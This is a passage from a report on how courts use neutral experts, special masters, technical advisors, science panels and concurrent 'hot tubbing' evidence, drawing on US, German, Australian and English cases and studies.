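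An earlier summary from the US National Science Foundation, which funded Cooper and Hall's research, was more cautious. NSF (1995) reported that a court-appointed expert did not "automatically" influence jurors more than the parties' experts did. The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, given the exception for corporations and the different cases involved, but the difference is a reason not to rely too heavily on either. The same research found that jurors relied more on an expert's credentials when the testimony was in complex language, and that they distrusted highly paid experts who seemed to testify often. A neutral expert with good credentials and no client should benefit from both tendencies, whatever the quality of the opinion.

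### Experts who don't know who hired them

An expert can be neutral without being appointed by a judge. Christopher Robertson, an American law professor, has proposed "blind expertise", in which a party that wants an expert asks an intermediary to pick a qualified one and pay for a review of the case. The expert forms an opinion without knowing which side made the request, and so has no client to please. The party can then present the expert at trial and point out that the opinion was blind.

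In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum (2012) showed a national sample of 275 mock jurors an online video of a staged medical malpractice trial with one medical expert for each side. They randomly presented one of the experts, or neither, as blind, and also varied whether the judge explained blinding to the jury.

When neither expert was blind, 46% of the jurors found negligence. A blind expert doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called them. Starting from 46%, roughly 63% of jurors would find negligence if the patient called a blind expert, and about 30% if the defence did. The blind expert also raised or lowered average damages by more than $100,000. Robertson and Yokum conclude that a party might sensibly use a blind expert even if the judge gives the jury no special instruction.

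These effects are large, but it's hard to say whether they led jurors to better verdicts. Robertson and Yokum had written negligent care into the case, so a blind expert for the patient moved jurors towards the intended answer and a blind expert for the defence moved them away from it. The extra trust is justified only if blind experts are right more often. That is plausible, since blinding removes a known source of bias, but the experiment compared verdicts and didn't test the experts' accuracy.

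Blinding an expert still leaves the party free to choose which opinions to use. If the party could order blind opinions until it got one it liked, it could again shop for experts, and jurors would trust the result more than before. Requiring the party to disclose how many blind opinions it had requested would mostly solve this problem.

### How often German judges follow their experts

German judges appoint experts routinely, so there are many more cases to study. Timmerbeil reports that German courts follow the court's expert 95% of the time, a figure he takes from a 1986 article by the jurist Horst Sendler, who was citing earlier empirical studies. Leitschuh's *Tatrichterliche Entscheidungen bei unsicherem Wissen* (2023), a German book on expert evidence in criminal trials, gathers several such findings. In one sample, about half of it criminal cases, courts adopted the expert's report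 schematically, referring to it only in stock phrases, 85% of the time. In homicide cases, they accepted the expert's conclusion on whether the defendant was criminally responsible about 95% of the time. Judges assessed handwriting reports critically or negatively in only 8% of cases.

Schmedes (2014), in *Analyse von Gerichtsverfahren mit zahnärztlich-prothetischem Bezug*, followed up 94 reports on dental prostheses that dentists at a university clinic in Halle had written for courts between 1995 and early 2012. She could compare the report with a judgment in 55% of the cases, or about 52. The judges followed the expert fully in all but one of these and partly in that one. The remaining cases ended without a judgment, or she could not obtain it. Schmedes, who wrote her dissertation at the same clinic, says the judges assessed the reports critically before agreeing, which may be true but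 can't be inferred from how often they agreed.

The American explanation for high agreement applies only partly in Germany, where judges don't save appointments for evenly balanced cases. But the court's expert is often the only source of expert evidence, because a private expert's report normally counts only as a party's argument. Many of the questions are also routine. Leitschuh gives blood alcohol measurement as an example of a standard method that leaves little to dispute.

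Another reason she gives is that it is hard for judges to reject a report. German appeal courts expect trial judges to make up their own minds, but a judge who departs from a report must normally show enough knowledge of the subject to justify it. Judges appoint experts because they lack that knowledge, so following the report is much easier than explaining why it is wrong.

A court-appointed expert's influence in Germany seems to depend on nobody of similar standing contradicting the report. Leitschuh argues that criminal courts there often can't reach a decision when well-funded defendants bring in their own experts. The prosecutions over thalidomide and toxic wood preservatives ended without a final judgment, as did the trial over the Eschede train disaster, in which experts disagreed about whether anyone could have foreseen that a wheel would break.

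### Does neutrality replace scrutiny?

Timmerbeil illustrates the danger with an invented case. Paul has his appendix removed, develops severe pains, and needs a second operation that costs $20,000. The only question is whether the first operation caused the pains. Most specialists use a method that implies it did, and a minority use one that implies it didn't. The judge appoints Emma, a well-known advocate of the minority method. She doesn't have to mention the majority's method in her report, and she leaves it out because it might confuse the judge. She also writes with care because she hopes for more appointments. Attacking her would mean criticising the judge's choice, so Paul's lawyer asks her just one polite question about the majority's method, and Paul loses.

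Emma is honest and has no stake in whether Paul or the hospital wins. But she favors one of the two methods, and neutrality between them is the only kind that matters in this case. A judge who checks only for ties to the parties will miss that preference.

The example can't show how often this happens, but parts of it match reports from real courts. German lawyers usually ask the court's expert only a few questions, and they aren't allowed to ask leading ones. The American judges whom Cecil and Willging interviewed also remembered little hard questioning of appointed experts. Some of those judges admired their experts enormously, which doesn't encourage close checking. One described his as "probably the most wonderful man I ever met".

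German evidence on the quality of expert reports also suggests that judges miss weak ones. Leitschuh cites literature according to which a large share of reports fall below minimum scientific standards. In a survey of German judges and prosecutors, just over 14% were largely dissatisfied with reports on criminal responsibility, and the experts' qualifications were among the main reasons. If judges were good at catching weak reports, one would expect them to reject more than one in twenty. However, a badly argued report can still reach the right answer. German judges may also appoint a second expert when the first fails to convince them, so agreement with the last expert could hide some earlier rejections.

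Judges do sometimes catch a bad report. heise online's *Court cancels fee* reports that the Darmstadt Regional Court refused to pay a surgeon's €2,374.50 bill because the judges believed AI had written much of his very short report and found it unusable. But a judge can notice that a report is oddly short and generic without knowing any surgery, and a medical mistake in a fluent, detailed report would be much harder to catch.

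The claim that judges and jurors stop scrutinizing neutral experts goes further than the evidence. One judge interviewed by Cecil and Willging said that the appointed expert had dominated in some areas while the parties' experts had "superior knowledge" in others, which suggests that the judge weighed them carefully. The most direct support for the claim is an experiment by Brekke and colleagues, which used a single staged trial. It is much safer to say that lawyers challenge neutral experts less than they challenge each other's experts, and that a neutral expert's mistakes are therefore more likely to remain uncorrected at judgment.

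### Measuring whether the influence is deserved

There is no figure for how often tribunals follow a neutral expert who is wrong. If an expert is again right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a tribunal that follows 95% of the expert's advice, right or wrong, decides 77 cases correctly. A tribunal that follows 95% of the right advice but only half of the wrong advice decides 86 correctly.

A German court that follows its expert on 95% of yes-or-no questions can't be more than five percentage points more accurate than the expert, however closely it scrutinizes the report. If the German figures are right, the accuracy of these decisions depends almost entirely on whom the judge appoints, and research on whether the reports are correct matters more than research on how judges weigh them.

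To find out whether a neutral expert moves judges toward the right answer, researchers would need cases in which the truth became clear later. For instance, tissue examined after a death might settle whether an asbestos plaintiff had the claimed disease. Where no such evidence exists, a panel of specialists could review the file without knowing who appointed each expert or how the case ended, although the panel can share the blind spots of its field. Researchers would also need to record what the judge thought before reading the neutral expert's report. To measure the effect of an appointment, a court could identify cases that seem to need a neutral expert and appoint one in a random half of them. Experiments on questions with known answers avoid some of these difficulties, but the people judging in them have far less at stake.

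Finding enough cases would be a problem in the United States. Estimating, to within ten percentage points, how often tribunals follow a wrong expert takes about 100 cases in which the expert was wrong. If neutral experts are right four times in five, a study would need about 500 appointments, more than twice the number that Cecil and Willging estimated all the federal judges in their survey had ever made. German courts could supply enough appointments, but someone would still have to work out which experts were wrong.

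## Using special masters, technical advisors and expert panels

The neutral experts described so far give evidence, and the tribunal evaluates it. A judge can also give an expert part of the court's own work, such as finding facts, or take an expert's advice in private. Hess (2001) explains in *Judges Cooperating with Scientists* that US federal judges act unlawfully if they hand too much of a decision to an outsider, because the Constitution reserves judicial power for judges with life tenure and protected pay.

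### Special masters

Under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can appoint a special master for any duty the parties agree to. If they don't agree, a master can find facts only on issues that no jury will decide, and only when the circumstances are exceptional or the case needs an accounting or a difficult calculation of damages. A master can also take on work before or after trial that no judge in the district can do effectively and in time.

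The appointment order states the master's duties and limits, which private conversations the master may have, how the judge will review the findings, and the master's pay, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Masters—United States*. The master then investigates or holds hearings and reports to the judge, and any party can object. The judge must decide every objection to a finding of fact afresh, unless the parties agree, with the court's approval, to a lighter review or to accept certain findings as final. The judge always decides objections on points of law afresh.

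In principle, the parties can challenge almost anything a special master decides. But the judge usually appointed the master because the matter was too long or technical to handle alone, and must now consider overruling the person who went through all the evidence. A party without its own expert may not know which findings to object to. Some judges whom Cecil and Willging interviewed preferred to appoint accountants as neutral witnesses under Rule 706, so that the parties could cross-examine them.

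Masters also supervise compliance with court orders. In 1981 a federal judge ordered Texas to relieve overcrowding in its prisons, hire more guards and provide adequate health care, and appointed a special master (Tarlton Law Library, *Prison Reform*). According to the National Institute of Corrections' *Handbook for Special Masters* (1983), such a master may collect data, hold hearings, write reports, interpret the order, plan compliance and advise the judge informally. The same person may therefore investigate a prison, rule on the findings and discuss them with the judge.

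Texas appealed. In *Ruiz v. Estelle* (1982), a federal appeals court let the appointment stand but narrowed the master's powers. He could monitor compliance and find facts, but could not run the prisons or take up complaints that belonged in separate lawsuits. The judge also could not presume that the master's findings were correct if they came from his own observations, without a formal hearing. This limit is sensible because a hearing would have given the prison authorities a chance to show that he had misunderstood something.

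### Technical advisors

The leading case on technical advisors is *Reilly v. United States* (1988), in which a baby, Heather Reilly, was injured during her birth at a naval hospital. The trial judge wanted an economist to help calculate her lost lifetime earnings. He telephoned one at Brown University and said only that the case involved an infant injured at birth and a question about loss of earning capacity. The economist asked whether the infant was Heather Reilly. The judge had to call three experts before he found a suitable one.

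The government argued on appeal that the judge should have followed Rule 706, which would have given it the right to question the advisor. The appeal court held that judges have an inherent power to appoint advisors, that Rule 706 covers only experts who testify, and that the government had objected too late. An advisor could be a "sounding board" for the judge but could not supply evidence. The court expected such appointments to be "hen's teeth rare". It recommended that judges put a full job description on the record and have advisors swear at the end that they had followed it.

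When a judge consults an expert privately, the parties cannot answer advice they never hear, and the line between explaining a subject and supplying evidence blurs. Suppose a child would have earned $30,000 a year for 45 years, and the court must use an interest rate to convert those earnings to a single sum payable today. The sum is about $885,000 at 2% and about $622,000 at 4%. A judge who privately asks an economist which rate is normal may think of the answer as background, but it can change the award by more than a quarter of a million dollars. If the economist had testified, the losing side could have argued that the rate was wrong for this child.

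A judge can check a law clerk's legal research, but appoints a technical advisor because he or she can't check the advisor's subject. This weakens the defence that judges already read textbooks and discuss cases privately with their clerks. Hess adds that no federal rule governs these appointments, and that appeal courts review them only for abuse of discretion, a standard very deferential to the trial judge. He thinks the problem has stayed small because appointments are rare, and worries that a project to find willing scientists for judges will make them more common. He suggests that appeal courts require safeguards everywhere, or that lawmakers write a rule for advisors modelled on Rule 706.

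### The breast implant panel in Oregon

In the 1990s, thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone gel breast implants, claiming that silicone had caused connective tissue diseases such as lupus. The evidence came from epidemiology, immunology, toxicology and rheumatology (the branch of medicine that deals with these diseases). In 1996 two federal judges, one of them in Oregon, each appointed a panel of scientists. Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001) studied both panels for the Federal Judicial Center in *Neutral Science Panels*. Their account of the Oregon panel relies on interviews held after the judge had ruled, which may have affected people's memories.

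Judge Robert Jones of Oregon had about 70 cases, in which the manufacturers had filed 25 motions to exclude the women's experts. He wanted advice on whether those experts' methods were sound, so he appointed technical advisors instead of witnesses. To find them, he appointed his first cousin Richard Jones, a prominent biochemist, as special master, and none of the lawyers objected.

Richard Jones started with about 75 names. Most of the people he contacted were interested but too busy. Many of the immunologists and toxicologists had worked with the manufacturers. A well-known local rheumatologist had written in a newspaper that implants were not linked to connective tissue disease, and most of Oregon's other rheumatologists had endorsed the statement, which ruled them out too. The judge eventually appointed an epidemiologist, an immunologist and a rheumatologist from Seattle. He later added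 a biochemist because he couldn't get a suitable toxicologist.

The parties' experts presented their views over four days, one for each subject. The opposing lawyers cross-examined them, and the judge and the advisors also asked questions. Jones did not allow questions about bias or research funding. The advisors then received boxes of articles, videotaped arguments from both sides, and five written questions from the judge. He asked, among other things, whether each expert had used accepted methods and reliable data, whether these supported the expert's conclusions, and what other evidence could justify a conclusion if epidemiological studies were missing or inconclusive.

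Each advisor wrote a report without seeing the others'. The immunologist and the rheumatologist rejected the reasoning of the women's experts, and the biochemist thought some of their chemical work was poorly documented and of debatable value. But the epidemiologist generally thought that the women's epidemiologists had used sound reasoning and accepted methods. Jones decided that the reports, taken together, pointed to the same conclusion, and he excluded the epidemiological evidence on other grounds. Several of the women's lawyers thought he had contradicted one of his own advisors. If the epidemiologist had advised Jones in private instead of in a report the lawyers could read, they might never have learned of the disagreement.

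Jones had initially assured the immunologist that he did not plan to hold a hearing at which lawyers would question the advisors. After the four-day hearing, the women's side asked for the protections of Rule 706, and he agreed to instruct the advisors in writing, communicate with them on the record and let the lawyers question them about the science. The questioning took place three days after the reports arrived, and almost all the women's lawyers and some defence lawyers found it inadequate.

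The process took about four months and cost about $76,000, which the parties paid. In December 1996, Jones excluded the women's evidence that implants caused systemic disease, meaning disease affecting the whole body. He suspended the ruling until the national panel reported. The cases then settled, so no appeal court reviewed it.

### The national panel

Judge Sam Pointer of Alabama was managing the pretrial stages of about 27,000 implant cases from across the country. In 1994 he rejected a manufacturer's suggestion to appoint a panel, because it would be expensive and the research was changing fast. By 1996 the two sides had switched positions, and the women's lawyers were asking for a panel. They feared that local judges would use panels to exclude their experts one court at a time, and thought they would get a fairer hearing from Pointer. One called the request "our last chance to keep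 the right to jury trials alive". The manufacturers now objected, mainly arguing that a judge in charge of pretrial matters had no power to appoint trial witnesses.

Pointer appointed his experts as witnesses under Rule 706. Lawyers would question them on video so that any court with an implant case could play the recording.

A six-person selection panel, including Richard Jones, spent six months looking for candidates and spoke to hundreds of scientists. They wanted active researchers, preferably full professors, who had taken no position on implants, so they ruled out anyone who had studied their effects. They also required candidates to sign a conflict-of-interest form. One candidate reported no conflicts by telephone, then refused to sign and disclosed a five-figure fee for testifying for a manufacturer six months earlier. All four scientists who eventually agreed to serve had declined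 at least once.

The four panel members were highly qualified and uncommitted on the question, but none had done research on silicone. They wanted to consult colleagues who had, as scientists normally do, but the court's restrictions made this difficult. They could ask the author of a study to clarify its data but not to interpret it, a distinction they found hard to apply. One member stopped asking colleagues for help after learning that the lawyers had been given their names.

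Pointer asked the panel how far existing research gave a reliable and reasonable scientific basis for concluding that implants cause or worsen a list of conditions. He also asked whether other qualified scientists could legitimately disagree with the panel's answer. The second question was useful because a judge deciding whether a jury may hear an expert needs to know whether the expert's view is a respectable minority position, which the judge can't learn from a panel that reports only its own opinion.

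A lawyer for the women objected that Pointer had told the panel to apply the standards of proof of their own disciplines. Scientists generally require more certainty than a civil court, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, so a panel could reject a claim that ought to succeed in court. The objection is right in principle, but the instruction probably made little difference here, because the epidemiologist found no association between implants and connective tissue disease.

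The parties sent the panel enough documents to fill more than 35 feet of shelves, so Pointer made each side list its forty most important articles for each expert. The panel reported in November 1998. The toxicologist concluded that implants had not made autoimmune disease more common or more severe in animals. The immunologist thought many studies were badly designed and found no sign that silicone disrupted women's immune cells. The rheumatologist noted that many of the reported complaints were common in the general population and could not identify any distinctive features connected with implants.

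### Questioning the national panel

Several of the scientists had thought the report would be their main product and were surprised to learn that they had to testify. In February 1999 each side had three hours to question each of them, with the questions submitted in advance. In April the lawyers questioned them again on video, over eight consecutive days.

The women's lawyers asked for the panel's notes and drafts. The manufacturers argued that the panel resembled a judge or arbitrator, whose deliberations are private. Pointer rejected the comparison because the scientists were witnesses. The parties could generally examine their work, though he limited access to private notes that he thought useless to anyone. If the panel had been deciding the case, he could reasonably have protected its deliberations, but he would have had to justify giving four scientists a judge's job.

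The questioning also revealed a possible conflict of interest. One panel member had raised money from a manufacturer for a conference that had nothing to do with implants. During screening, the member disclosed a $5,000 contribution from one company but not $500 from another. The women's lawyers asked Pointer to remove the member and withdraw the whole report. He refused, but let them cross-examine the member about it at length. He found the work unbiased and had deliberately allowed contacts on unrelated subjects. Pointer wrote of a "cultural chasm" between scientists, who mostly judge research by the published paper, and lawyers, who also ask what may have influenced the researcher.

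His refusal seems right on these facts, but the episode is a good argument for letting the parties ask about bias, because a careful selection process missed the second payment. Nobody had screened the statistician on the same member's team either, and a subsidiary of the manufacturer was funding the statistician's other work.

### What the panels cost and what they changed

The national panel took more than three years and cost $939,984, of which the federal judiciary paid $733,645. The parties paid at least another $1.16 million for two lawyers to represent the scientists, and by December 2000 editing the videos had cost about $165,000. These sums total about $2.26 million, or roughly $84 for each of the 27,000 cases, compared with nearly $1,100 a case for the Oregon panel. Using one panel for many cases is much cheaper per case, but a mistake by the panel affects all of them.

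By March 2001 the videos still weren't ready, and most of the cases had settled. The written report, which Pointer had regarded as an intermediate step, probably had more effect. Cases kept settling at about the same rate, but claims for systemic disease lost their value in negotiations. Courts cited the report, together with other reviews, when they excluded experts who blamed implants for disease. In one case, a federal judge kept the panel's findings from the jury, which awarded $10 million. He later overturned the award because he found no reliable scientific basis for it.

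A committee of the US Institute of Medicine reviewed the safety of implants in 1999 and reached conclusions consistent with those of both panels. This is good evidence that the panels reported the science of the time fairly. It is weaker evidence that the science was right, because the committee worked from much the same studies. It also can't show whether courts would have gone wrong without the panels.

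### The vaccine court

Pointer's panel answered one set of questions, while the US vaccine court hears technical cases continuously. A 1986 law requires people who believe a childhood vaccine injured them to claim against a government compensation fund before they can sue the manufacturer. Special masters at the US Court of Federal Claims hear these claims without a jury and, unlike masters under Rule 53, decide the cases themselves. A judge of the court can set aside their findings of fact only on narrow grounds, for example if they are arbitrary, and the losing side can then go to a federal appeal court.

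The vaccine court's special masters faced their hardest test when about 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism. The court handled the claims through test cases. Under one theory, the cause was the combination of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury that was used in other vaccines. Under another, the cause was thimerosal alone. Three special masters each decided one test case on each theory. In February 2009 all three rejected the combined theory, in *Cedillo*, *Hazlehurst* and *Snyder*. In March 2010 they rejected the thimerosal theory, in *King*, *Mead* and *Dwyer*. Appeals in *Cedillo* and *Hazlehurst* failed.

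Using three masters reduced the risk that one person's misunderstanding would decide thousands of claims. The masters weren't fully independent of one another, because they considered much of the same expert testimony. Large epidemiological studies have also found no link between these vaccines and autism, so the masters appear to have reached the right answer without a neutral expert.

Special masters probably became better at this work through practice. They hear similar medical arguments year after year, often from the same witnesses, and can learn which experts overstate their case. But a master who has rejected a theory several times may not give a better version of it a fair hearing. Because courts review these masters' decisions narrowly, such a mistake is harder to correct than one made by a master under Rule 53.

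### Technical committees that supervise companies

Courts may also need technical help after a judgment, to find out whether a company is obeying it. When Microsoft settled the US government's competition case in the early 2000s, the judgment set up a three-member technical committee with access to the company's source code. The committee could report problems to the government, but nobody could use its findings as evidence in court and its members could not testify, so the government would have had to prove any breach independently.

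Courts have recently imposed similar arrangements on Google. In *Epic Games v. Google*, a case about the Android app store, the trial judge ordered the companies to form a three-person committee, with each company choosing one member and those two choosing the third. The committee tries to resolve technical disputes about compliance, and either company can take an unresolved dispute to the judge. An appeal court upheld the order in July 2025, and the companies later asked the judge to change its terms. In the US government's separate case over Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta set the membership rules for another committee in December 2025. Its members must be experts in fields such as software engineering, artificial intelligence and data security, and they help enforce an order that Google share some search data with competitors.

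These committees work with confidential code and data, so outsiders can't easily check their conclusions. The limit from *Ruiz* would suit them. A committee's private inspection is a good way to discover a problem, but a judge shouldn't presume its conclusions are correct until the company and its opponents have had a chance to answer them.

### What each arrangement leaves open to challenge

| Arrangement | What the parties see | Can they question the expert? | Who can reject the expert's view |
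|---|---|---|---|
| Special master under Rule 53 | The report and any hearings | Not normally, but they can object to the report | The judge, who decides objections afresh |
| Technical advisor, as in *Reilly* | Perhaps only a job description and a sworn statement | No | The judge, whom the parties can't help |
| Oregon panel | The judge's questions and the four reports | Yes, briefly, on the science only | The judge |
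| National panel | The report and some of the notes | Yes, at length, including on bias | The judge or jury in each case |
| Vaccine court special master | The hearing and a written decision | They question each other's experts, not the master | A judge, on narrow grounds |
| Technical committee in *Epic v. Google* | The committee's position on a dispute | No set procedure for it | The judge, if a party asks |

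The national panel gave the parties the most opportunity to challenge the experts' work, but it was so expensive that only a very large group of cases could justify it. The Oregon procedure looks like the better model for an ordinary dispute, because the parties could see what the advisors thought and respond before the judge ruled, through written questions, separate reports and a hearing. Its worst faults were the short time for questions and the ban on asking about bias, both of which a judge could easily correct.

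## Hearing opposing experts together

Concurrent evidence uses the parties' own experts, rather than adding a neutral expert, special master or panel to the case. The experts take the oath together, sit side by side and discuss the disputed points one at a time, while the judge controls the discussion. Lawyers call this "hot tubbing" because the experts share the witness box.

### From Australia to England

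Concurrent evidence began in Australian competition cases, where Justice John Lockhart helped introduce it as president of the Trade Practices Tribunal. Rares cites a 1985 insurance dispute in the Supreme Court of New South Wales as one of its first uses in a court. Australia's *Federal Court Amendment Rules 1998 (No. 3)* then provided for experts to answer similar questions at the same stage of a hearing and to comment on one another's evidence.

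New South Wales also has a specialist court for planning and environmental disputes, the Land and Environment Court, which at first relied heavily on neutral experts. Between March 2004 and April 2005 it appointed 171 experts. In 2010 it appointed none, and the parties agreed on a joint expert only five times. *‘Hot-Tubbing’*, a 2015 paper by the court's Justice Pepper, attributes the change partly to doubts about the fairness of court-appointed experts and partly to the court's use of commissioners with technical expertise. By then, concurrent evidence was the court's normal procedure. Peter McClellan, the chief judge who had encouraged the appointments, had also promoted concurrent evidence and later brought it to the Supreme Court.

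The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then reviewed federal government decisions, adopted it too, which fitted the defence of opposing experts by its president, Downes.

The method reached England through Sir Rupert Jackson, an appeal judge who visited Australia in 2009 while reviewing the cost of civil litigation. In *Concurrent Expert Evidence* (2016), Jackson recalls judges and practitioners in New South Wales telling him that it saved time and money. A pilot that required both sides' consent began in Manchester's specialist courts in June 2010. The rule that followed in April 2013 lets a judge order the procedure even if a party objects.

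Concurrent evidence required less change in England than in Australia, where months could pass in some trials between the testimony of one side's expert and the other's. The Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and ‘Hot-Tubbing’ in English Litigation Since the ‘Jackson Reforms’* (2016), a study by an official advisory body, notes that English courts already heard opposing experts one after the other and generally made them meet before trial. The main change in England was the discussion in the courtroom.

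### The meeting and the joint report

Each expert normally writes a separate report first. The experts in each discipline then meet, usually without the lawyers, and write a joint report on what they agree on, what they dispute and why.

The current English rules, published by the Ministry of Justice, also require the joint report to list any action that might resolve a disagreement and any important issue that nobody had raised. The list of actions could be especially useful, because two engineers who disagree about a building may still agree on a test that would settle the matter. In the case of the school and the seismic fault, it might have prompted the necessary tests before the trial instead of after it.

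An English expert doesn't need the client's permission to sign the joint report. An expert who significantly changes an opinion must add a note explaining why. McClellan's *Concurrent evidence*, a guide for judges, explains that in New South Wales nobody may refer at the hearing to what the experts said at their meeting unless the parties agree. An expert can therefore concede a point without worrying that a lawyer will quote the conversation later. The Federal Court of Australia's *Draft Instructions for Expert Conferences* forbid experts to show the lawyers drafts of the joint report, even after the meeting.

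These protections address problems courts have met. Pepper describes experts at the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales who reached agreement at the meeting, then withdrew or modified their positions after talking to lawyers. Others refused to agree on matters that they then accepted on the first day of the hearing, which wasted the parties' money.

Rares first experienced concurrent evidence as a barrister, in a case about the value of an easement, a right over someone else's land. The expert reports made a pile more than a metre high, but apart from the valuers, most of the experts eventually agreed on every point in their joint reports. Two valuers still put the easement at $20 million to $30 million, while two others put it at little more than $1 million. The court heard all four together in a day and a quarter, and Rares estimates that separate cross-examinations would have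 taken well over six days. The joint reports had already settled most of the other disputes, so a court could gain a good deal from such reports even without hearing the experts together.

Queensland's Planning and Environment Court makes the experts confer before they write individual reports. Judge Rackemann of that court argues that concurrent evidence at trial comes too late to replace good management earlier. Experts who haven't yet signed an opinion have less to defend, so conferring first should make agreement easier. But the judge then can't see what each expert thought before hearing from the other. In the Oregon breast implant cases, the advisors' separate reports revealed a disagreement that a joint report might have hidden.

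A joint report can also overstate agreement. One lawyer told the Civil Justice Council that a judge had refused cross-examination on issues the experts appeared to have settled in their report. If two experts accept the same sentence but understand it differently, such a refusal stops the parties from finding out.

### What happens in court

The disagreements in the joint report become the agenda, which the judge may write or ask the parties to propose. Several English judges prefer to write it themselves, because parties tend to include too many issues. Some parties do so out of caution, and others may want to give an impressive expert more time in front of the judge.

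The experts usually give evidence after the ordinary witnesses have finished. They take the oath and sit together with room for their papers. Rares once had seven experts sit in the jury box with a single microphone, and only the person holding it could speak. The judge explains that the session will be a discussion, unlike the experts' usual experience of court.

In the Australian practice that Rares describes, each expert then outlines the main issues in their own words, and the others may comment. English judges are less fond of opening statements. In *Streetmap v Google* (2016), a competition case about online maps, Mr Justice Roth gave each economist 10 to 15 minutes, but later doubted that this had helped much. He and another judge, David Waksman, also worried that an opening statement could make an expert sound like an advocate.

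The judge then works through the agenda one issue at a time. Under the English procedure, the judge asks each expert for an opinion, asks questions about it, and may invite the other expert to comment or to question the first expert directly. Roth let the two economists question each other. Judge David Grant, who hears construction cases, preferred to ask one expert to comment on the other's evidence.

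Counsel then question the experts. If one expert gives an unfavourable or confusing answer, counsel can immediately ask the other about it. Rares argues that this discourages evasive answers, because an expert knows that a colleague may expose them on the spot. It also saves counsel from pursuing a point only because they have misunderstood the science. But counsel lose some help, because their own expert can't whisper advice from the row behind while giving evidence, and can't discuss the evidence with them during an adjournment.

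Before the session ends, an expert may have a last chance to explain a point that the questioning left unclear. Rares considers this important for fairness, and lets counsel question the expert again if the explanation raises something new. In the more compact English version, the judge may summarise each expert's position and ask the expert to confirm or correct it, which also gives the judge a reliable note for the judgment.

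In *ASIC v Cassimatis* (2016), a case about financial advice, two experts disagreed over whether an assessment of investment risk should include a client's family home. When they gave evidence together, it emerged that one was considering the risk to all of the client's assets, and the other the risk that investment losses would force the client to sell the home. Once they recognised this, they mostly agreed about the analysis. A cross-examiner might also have brought this out, but only after realising that the experts were answering different questions.

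### A worked example: Re Baby X

In *Re Baby X* (2011), an English family court had to decide a dispute about the care of a disabled child. Three experts had analysed the key issues. With everyone's agreement, Mr Justice Ryder heard them together, two years before the procedure entered the English civil rules.

The judge first drew up an agenda from the experts' reports and discussions, and asked counsel to contribute. The three experts took the oath together. He then took one topic at a time and put the same questions to each expert so he could compare their answers directly. He encouraged them to add to or explain their own evidence and one another's, and chaired the resulting discussion. After he finished a topic, each advocate could examine, cross-examine and re-examine each expert on it.

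Ryder wrote that the experts might have been expected to take two days but finished within four hours. If a court hears about five hours of evidence a day, this saved roughly six hours. He also praised them for concentrating on the key issues instead of "adversarial point scoring".

The time saved is the judge's estimate, since nobody heard the same evidence the ordinary way, and it leaves out the time he spent preparing the agenda. The advocates kept their right to cross-examine, but asking the experts the same questions first, one topic at a time, may have left the advocates with much less to ask.

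### Four ways to arrange the evidence

The Civil Justice Council found that English judges used the term "hot tubbing" for sessions that worked quite differently from one another, and it set out several forms.

| Form | How it works | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Back-to-back | Counsel question one side's expert on an issue, then the other's, before moving to the next issue | Long lists of separate items, such as building defects or the care an injured person needs |
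| Judge-led | The judge questions the experts together, and counsel follow | Disputes over a range of figures, such as valuations, and other issues that discussion is likely to narrow |
| Hybrid | The judge leads part of the questioning and counsel conduct a fuller cross-examination | Complex disputes, or cases in which one side also challenges an expert's credibility |
| Teach-in | An expert teaches the judge the subject before the trial | Highly technical cases, such as patent disputes |

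Back-to-back evidence lets the judge hear the opposing opinions close together without having to lead a discussion. But the experts don't really talk to each other, so this format is less likely to reveal that they have been answering different questions.

The timetable in *Fluor v ZPMC*, a 2016 case about steel piles for an offshore wind farm, shows how a hybrid can divide the time. Each side could choose up to six topics in each of three disciplines. For each topic, the judge would spend about ten minutes asking the experts to summarise their opinions and identify their disagreements. Counsel would then cross-examine, and the judge would finish by asking each expert what the real dispute was. For twelve topics in one discipline, the order allowed two hours for the opening discussion, four for cross-examination and one and a half for the closing discussion, so counsel kept just over half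 the time. This looks like a good arrangement for a hard case, because the judge learns what the dispute is before cross-examination and can check afterwards whether anything has changed.

A teach-in covers the subject but not the dispute. In a patent case that later settled, Mr Justice Birss spent a day with a neutral scientist who had prepared lessons on five topics. She didn't know the specific issues in the case, and the parties received her materials afterwards. This was more open than the private advice in *Reilly*, although the parties still couldn't hear the conversation. Waksman suggested letting the parties' own experts teach the judge in front of counsel, which would be cheaper and would expose any slanted explanation. The judge would need to stop the experts if they started arguing the case.

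### Choices that can change the result

Judges have to decide how actively to question the experts. In England, the judge asks the first questions. In New South Wales, an appeal court held in 2004 that judges may question concurrent experts to clarify their evidence, but may not cross-examine them or challenge what they say. A judge who goes beyond clarification may test an opinion more thoroughly, but may also appear to have taken a side.

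A judge needs a lot of preparation to lead the experts' discussion well. Mr Justice Edwards-Stuart, who heard the wind farm case, compared it to preparing notes for a cross-examination in each discipline. Jackson replies that a judge must master the evidence sooner or later, and that doing it early makes the judgment easier to write. That is true if the case reaches judgment, but the effort can be wasted if the parties settle. A poorly prepared judge should probably leave the questions to counsel, since a judge who has misunderstood the issue may steer the discussion away from it.

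The order of speaking can leave an expert unable to reply. One expert told the Civil Justice Council about sitting first in a row of three, followed by two opposing experts. They could respond to the first expert's evidence, but the first expert had to interrupt and ask the judge for permission to respond to theirs. Judges can avoid this by changing who goes first and returning to the first speaker before closing each topic.

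A party with more experts than its opponent can get more speaking time and make its view look more widely held. In one English case that settled before trial, the claimant would have had one expert and the defendants four. Judges can limit this advantage by making the larger side choose a lead expert for each issue. Large groups aren't always a problem, though. A doctor who testified alongside seven other experts in New South Wales thought everyone had plenty of opportunity to speak.

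Joint sessions are harder to run when a party accuses an expert of dishonesty, bias or incompetence. The Civil Justice Council recommended ordinary cross-examination for these accusations, while Rares thinks counsel can cross-examine effectively within a joint session. It is safest to question the expert alone about the accusation, then hold the joint discussion of the science if it is still useful. A party should raise the accusation early, since a challenge on the first day of trial can disrupt the timetable.

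Judges also disagree about whether they need a transcript. Roth thought one was effectively essential, because a judge who is asking questions can't take proper notes. Mr Justice Hayden managed without one in *Re N* (2015), a case about life-sustaining treatment for a woman with advanced multiple sclerosis, but counsel led the questioning there, which left him free to write. In 2016 a transcriber in court cost about £800 to £850 a day, plus copies, so a transcript may be too expensive for a small claim.

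### The current rules

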